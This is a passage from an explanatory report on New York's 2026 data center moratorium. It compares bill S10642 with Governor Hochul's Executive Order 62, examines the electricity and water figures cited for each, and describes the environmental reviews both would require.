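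PolitiFact made the most direct public challenge to the numbers when it rated the household comparison "Mostly False" in May. Nadeau's objection doesn't depend on the 9,000 MW figure being wrong, because a pause would delay even more construction jobs if developers did build that much.

### The bill the legislature passed

Gonzalez introduced S10642, the Responsible Data Center Development Act, on 1 June. Assemblymember Didi Barrett, who chairs the Assembly's energy committee, sponsored the companion bill, A11560. Both houses passed it on 4 June. TechInformed's *New York may temporarily freeze new large data centers* gives the Senate vote as 43 to 17, while Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* gives it as 44 to 16 and the Assembly vote as 102 to 39.

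The New York State Senate's *Responsible Data Center Development Act* (2026) has no findings, so it omits the earlier figures of 9,000 MW, 28 million households and 18.5 million households. It also omits the claims unrelated to electricity and water, such as the warning in finding 10 of the New York State Senate print of S9144 that AI would produce up to 5 million tons of electronic waste a year by 2030. The only megawatt figures left are thresholds. A site needs a peak demand of 1 MW to count as a data center, some energy and labor rules start at 5 MW, and the pause applies from 20 MW.

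Dropping the findings did not change anyone's legal duties. It also spared the sponsors from defending the numbers again, though nothing shows that this was the reason.

The pause in S10642 is much weaker than the one in S9144. It lasts one year and stops only the Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC) from issuing approvals, so other state agencies and local governments can still issue theirs. Data centers already under construction when the law takes effect are exempt. S9144 would have kept the pause in place until regulators finished their rules, but S10642 would let DEC start issuing permits again after a year even if it had not finished its study of data centers.

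Gonzalez's bill also defines a closed-loop cooling system, one of the measures a developer might have to fund to protect local water. The definition allows "make-up and blow-down losses" (fresh water added to replace what the system loses, and water drained to remove minerals) as long as fresh water intake is "minimal". The bill gives no number for "minimal". An evaporative tower that uses millions of gallons a day would presumably not qualify, but a dry cooler that sprays water on hot days could be harder to classify.

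### The figures in Hochul's order

Hochul signed Executive Order No. 62 on 14 July, directing the DEC to stop processing most unfinished permit applications for data centers that "consume or can consume" at least 50 MW. The legislature's pause would therefore cover a 30 MW data center, but Hochul's would not. Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* adds that the order does not affect local permits and exempts data centers used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care.

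For electricity, the order cites nearly 12 GW of requests in NYISO's queue as of May 2026, including more than 8 GW that arrived in 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). The date is odd because the total matches neither NYISO's count of 12,670 MW from all large loads on 1 May nor the figure of about 11,000 MW from data centers alone that month.

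"Nearly 12" fits the year-end total of 11,946 MW better. The New York Public Service Commission had used 11.9 GW in February, in the order that opened its case on large-load connections, and NYISO's market monitor had published the 8 GW figure for 2025. Hochul's staff may have combined these two figures and attached a newer date. Or they may have taken the 12,670 MW and left out Micron's chip factories, which gives 11,614 MW.

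Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center* describes the entire queue of nearly 12 GW as data center requests. That is probably too broad, because the queue also includes factories.

The larger total brings the old household comparison closer to the truth. On 13 July, the day before Hochul acted, Food & Water Watch (2026) published a letter from supporters urging her to sign the legislature's bill. The letter again used "double" to compare the energy demand of proposed data centers with that of households. The table compares each total with New York households' average demand of 5.79 GW in 2024.

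| Date in 2026 | Where the total appeared | Power requested | Multiple of household use at full power | Multiple at a load factor of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | S9144, finding 3 | More than 9,000 MW | 1.55 | 1.24 |
| 5 March | Krueger and Kelles's op-ed | 9,500 MW | 1.64 | 1.31 |
| May | Gonzalez's speech in Albany | 11,000 MW | 1.90 | 1.52 |
| 5 June | Gonzalez's press release | 9,682 MW | 1.67 | 1.34 |
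| 14 July | Executive order | Nearly 12,000 MW | About 2.1 | About 1.7 |

By May, "approximately double" fairly described what data centers would use if developers built everything they had requested and ran it at full power all year, but NYISO expected data centers to use far less.

The order is less specific about water. King (2026), in *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY*, reported that Hochul wanted to address concerns about utility bills and the depletion of natural resources. Beveridge & Diamond's summary of the order mentions no quantity of water, but it also omits the 12 GW figure, so this is weak evidence that the order gives none. The summary says Hochul told the DEC to assess whether the state needs new regulations, guidance or reporting on data centers' water demands.

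### Where the bill and the order stood in December

Six months after the vote, Hochul had neither signed nor vetoed S10642. On 2 December, Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* that the bill had not yet reached her desk. Gonzalez spoke at a rally that day, and environmental groups and many upstate residents wanted Hochul to sign the bill. The law firm Hodgson Russ had predicted in *Governor Hochul signs first statewide data center moratorium in the U.S* that she would probably veto it by the end of the year because she had already issued her own order.

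The order remained in force. Hochul described the pause as lasting a year, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) says it continues until the Department of Public Service completes an environmental review. By that account, the pause will extend past July 2027 if the review isn't ready by then.

### The review under the executive order

Only the executive order's study is under way. Hochul told the Department of Public Service, the staff of the Public Service Commission, to start a proceeding within 60 days and prepare a generic environmental impact statement with the DEC (Thompson Hine's *New York Hits Pause on Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026)). The statement must review data centers as a group rather than a single project, and cover energy demand, water use and quality, air pollution, noise and effects on disadvantaged communities. Randolph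 (2026), in *Why New York State put giant data centers on hold*, described the task as working out how to measure data centers' effects.

The department placed the review in the commission's existing case on large-load connections. In September it released a draft scope, which lists the subjects the review will cover. The local news site Fingerlakes1.com reported in *New York data center review will examine utility costs* (2026) that the draft includes energy use, surface water and groundwater, the construction and operation of large data centers, possible changes to connection and cost rules, and the alternative of taking no action.

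Critics thought this was too narrow. They argued that the draft still limited the review to grid connections and their effect on rates, the issues the commission had opened the case to address in February. In readMedia's *Protect New Yorkers From AI Data Centers!* (2026), the environmental law group Earthjustice and 23 other organizations asked the commission to study all the effects of data centers, including those on water, instead of only the effects of new connection rules. They also wanted defined roles for the DEC and the Department of Health.

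A review's scope can include a topic without requiring measurements that would help check the disputed figures. A review could discuss groundwater, for example, without estimating how much water data centers withdraw or how much evaporates. Neither Beveridge & Diamond's summary of the order nor the Fingerlakes1.com article mentions a requirement to report water withdrawal and consumption separately, or to distinguish peak from average electricity demand.

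Krueger, Kelles and 54 other legislators asked for a 120-day comment period and five public hearings. In their announcement, the New York State Senate's *Legislators Urge PSC To Allow More Time For Public Comment* (2026), they warn that the review can't cover anything missing from the final scope. The commission had allowed 30 days, then added two weeks, which moved the deadline to the day after the November election, according to readMedia's *STOP THE RUSH TO BUILD AI DATA CENTERS!* (2026).

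So far the state has published the draft scope and the presentations from a technical conference on 28 October. Neither is a new measurement of data centers' electricity or water use. Earthjustice said in readMedia's *Experts and Advocates Tell Hochul* (2026) that the presenters assumed fossil fuels would power data centers until 2035 to 2040. On 16 November it asked for a second conference on renewable energy. The fossil fuel assumption also affects the water estimates, because gas plants that use steam consume water for cooling, while wind and solar farms need very little.

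### The study that S10642 would require

If Hochul signs the legislature's bill, the DEC will have to produce a separate report under much more precise instructions. The department would have to give the average and peak load of existing data centers, list active proposals, project future growth, and report how much electricity data centers use and where it comes from. The New York State Senate text requires projections covering "both the proposed and projected growth" of data centers, which would help separate developers' requests from what the state expects them to build.

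For water, the department would have to report:

- the amount data centers use for cooling, its sources and the daily rate of consumption
- the amount they withdraw and the amount they discharge, with the locations and water temperatures
- the amount that evaporates or otherwise doesn't return to the state's waters
- projections of how these amounts will change

It would also have to examine how data centers would affect the budgets and construction plans of local water systems. That should include demand on the hottest days, although the bill doesn't explicitly require a peak-day figure. Water used at power plants isn't on the list either, but the department could add it because the list is a minimum.

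The department may have trouble getting the data for the study. The section requiring the study doesn't oblige operators to share their meter readings, and few companies publish them. Developers of new sites would have to explain their projected energy and water use before a public hearing, but this would provide only forecasts for individual projects, and only once developers were seeking permits.

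The department would have 18 months to finish, including at least 120 days for public comment on a draft and hearings in at least five regions. S10642 makes 18 months the deadline, while S9144 had made it the earliest date for its study. If Hochul signed the bill in December 2026, the draft would have to come out by about February 2028 and the final report by June 2028. The bill's one-year pause would end in December 2027, so the department could approve large data centers for six months before it had to publish its count of the electricity and water they use.
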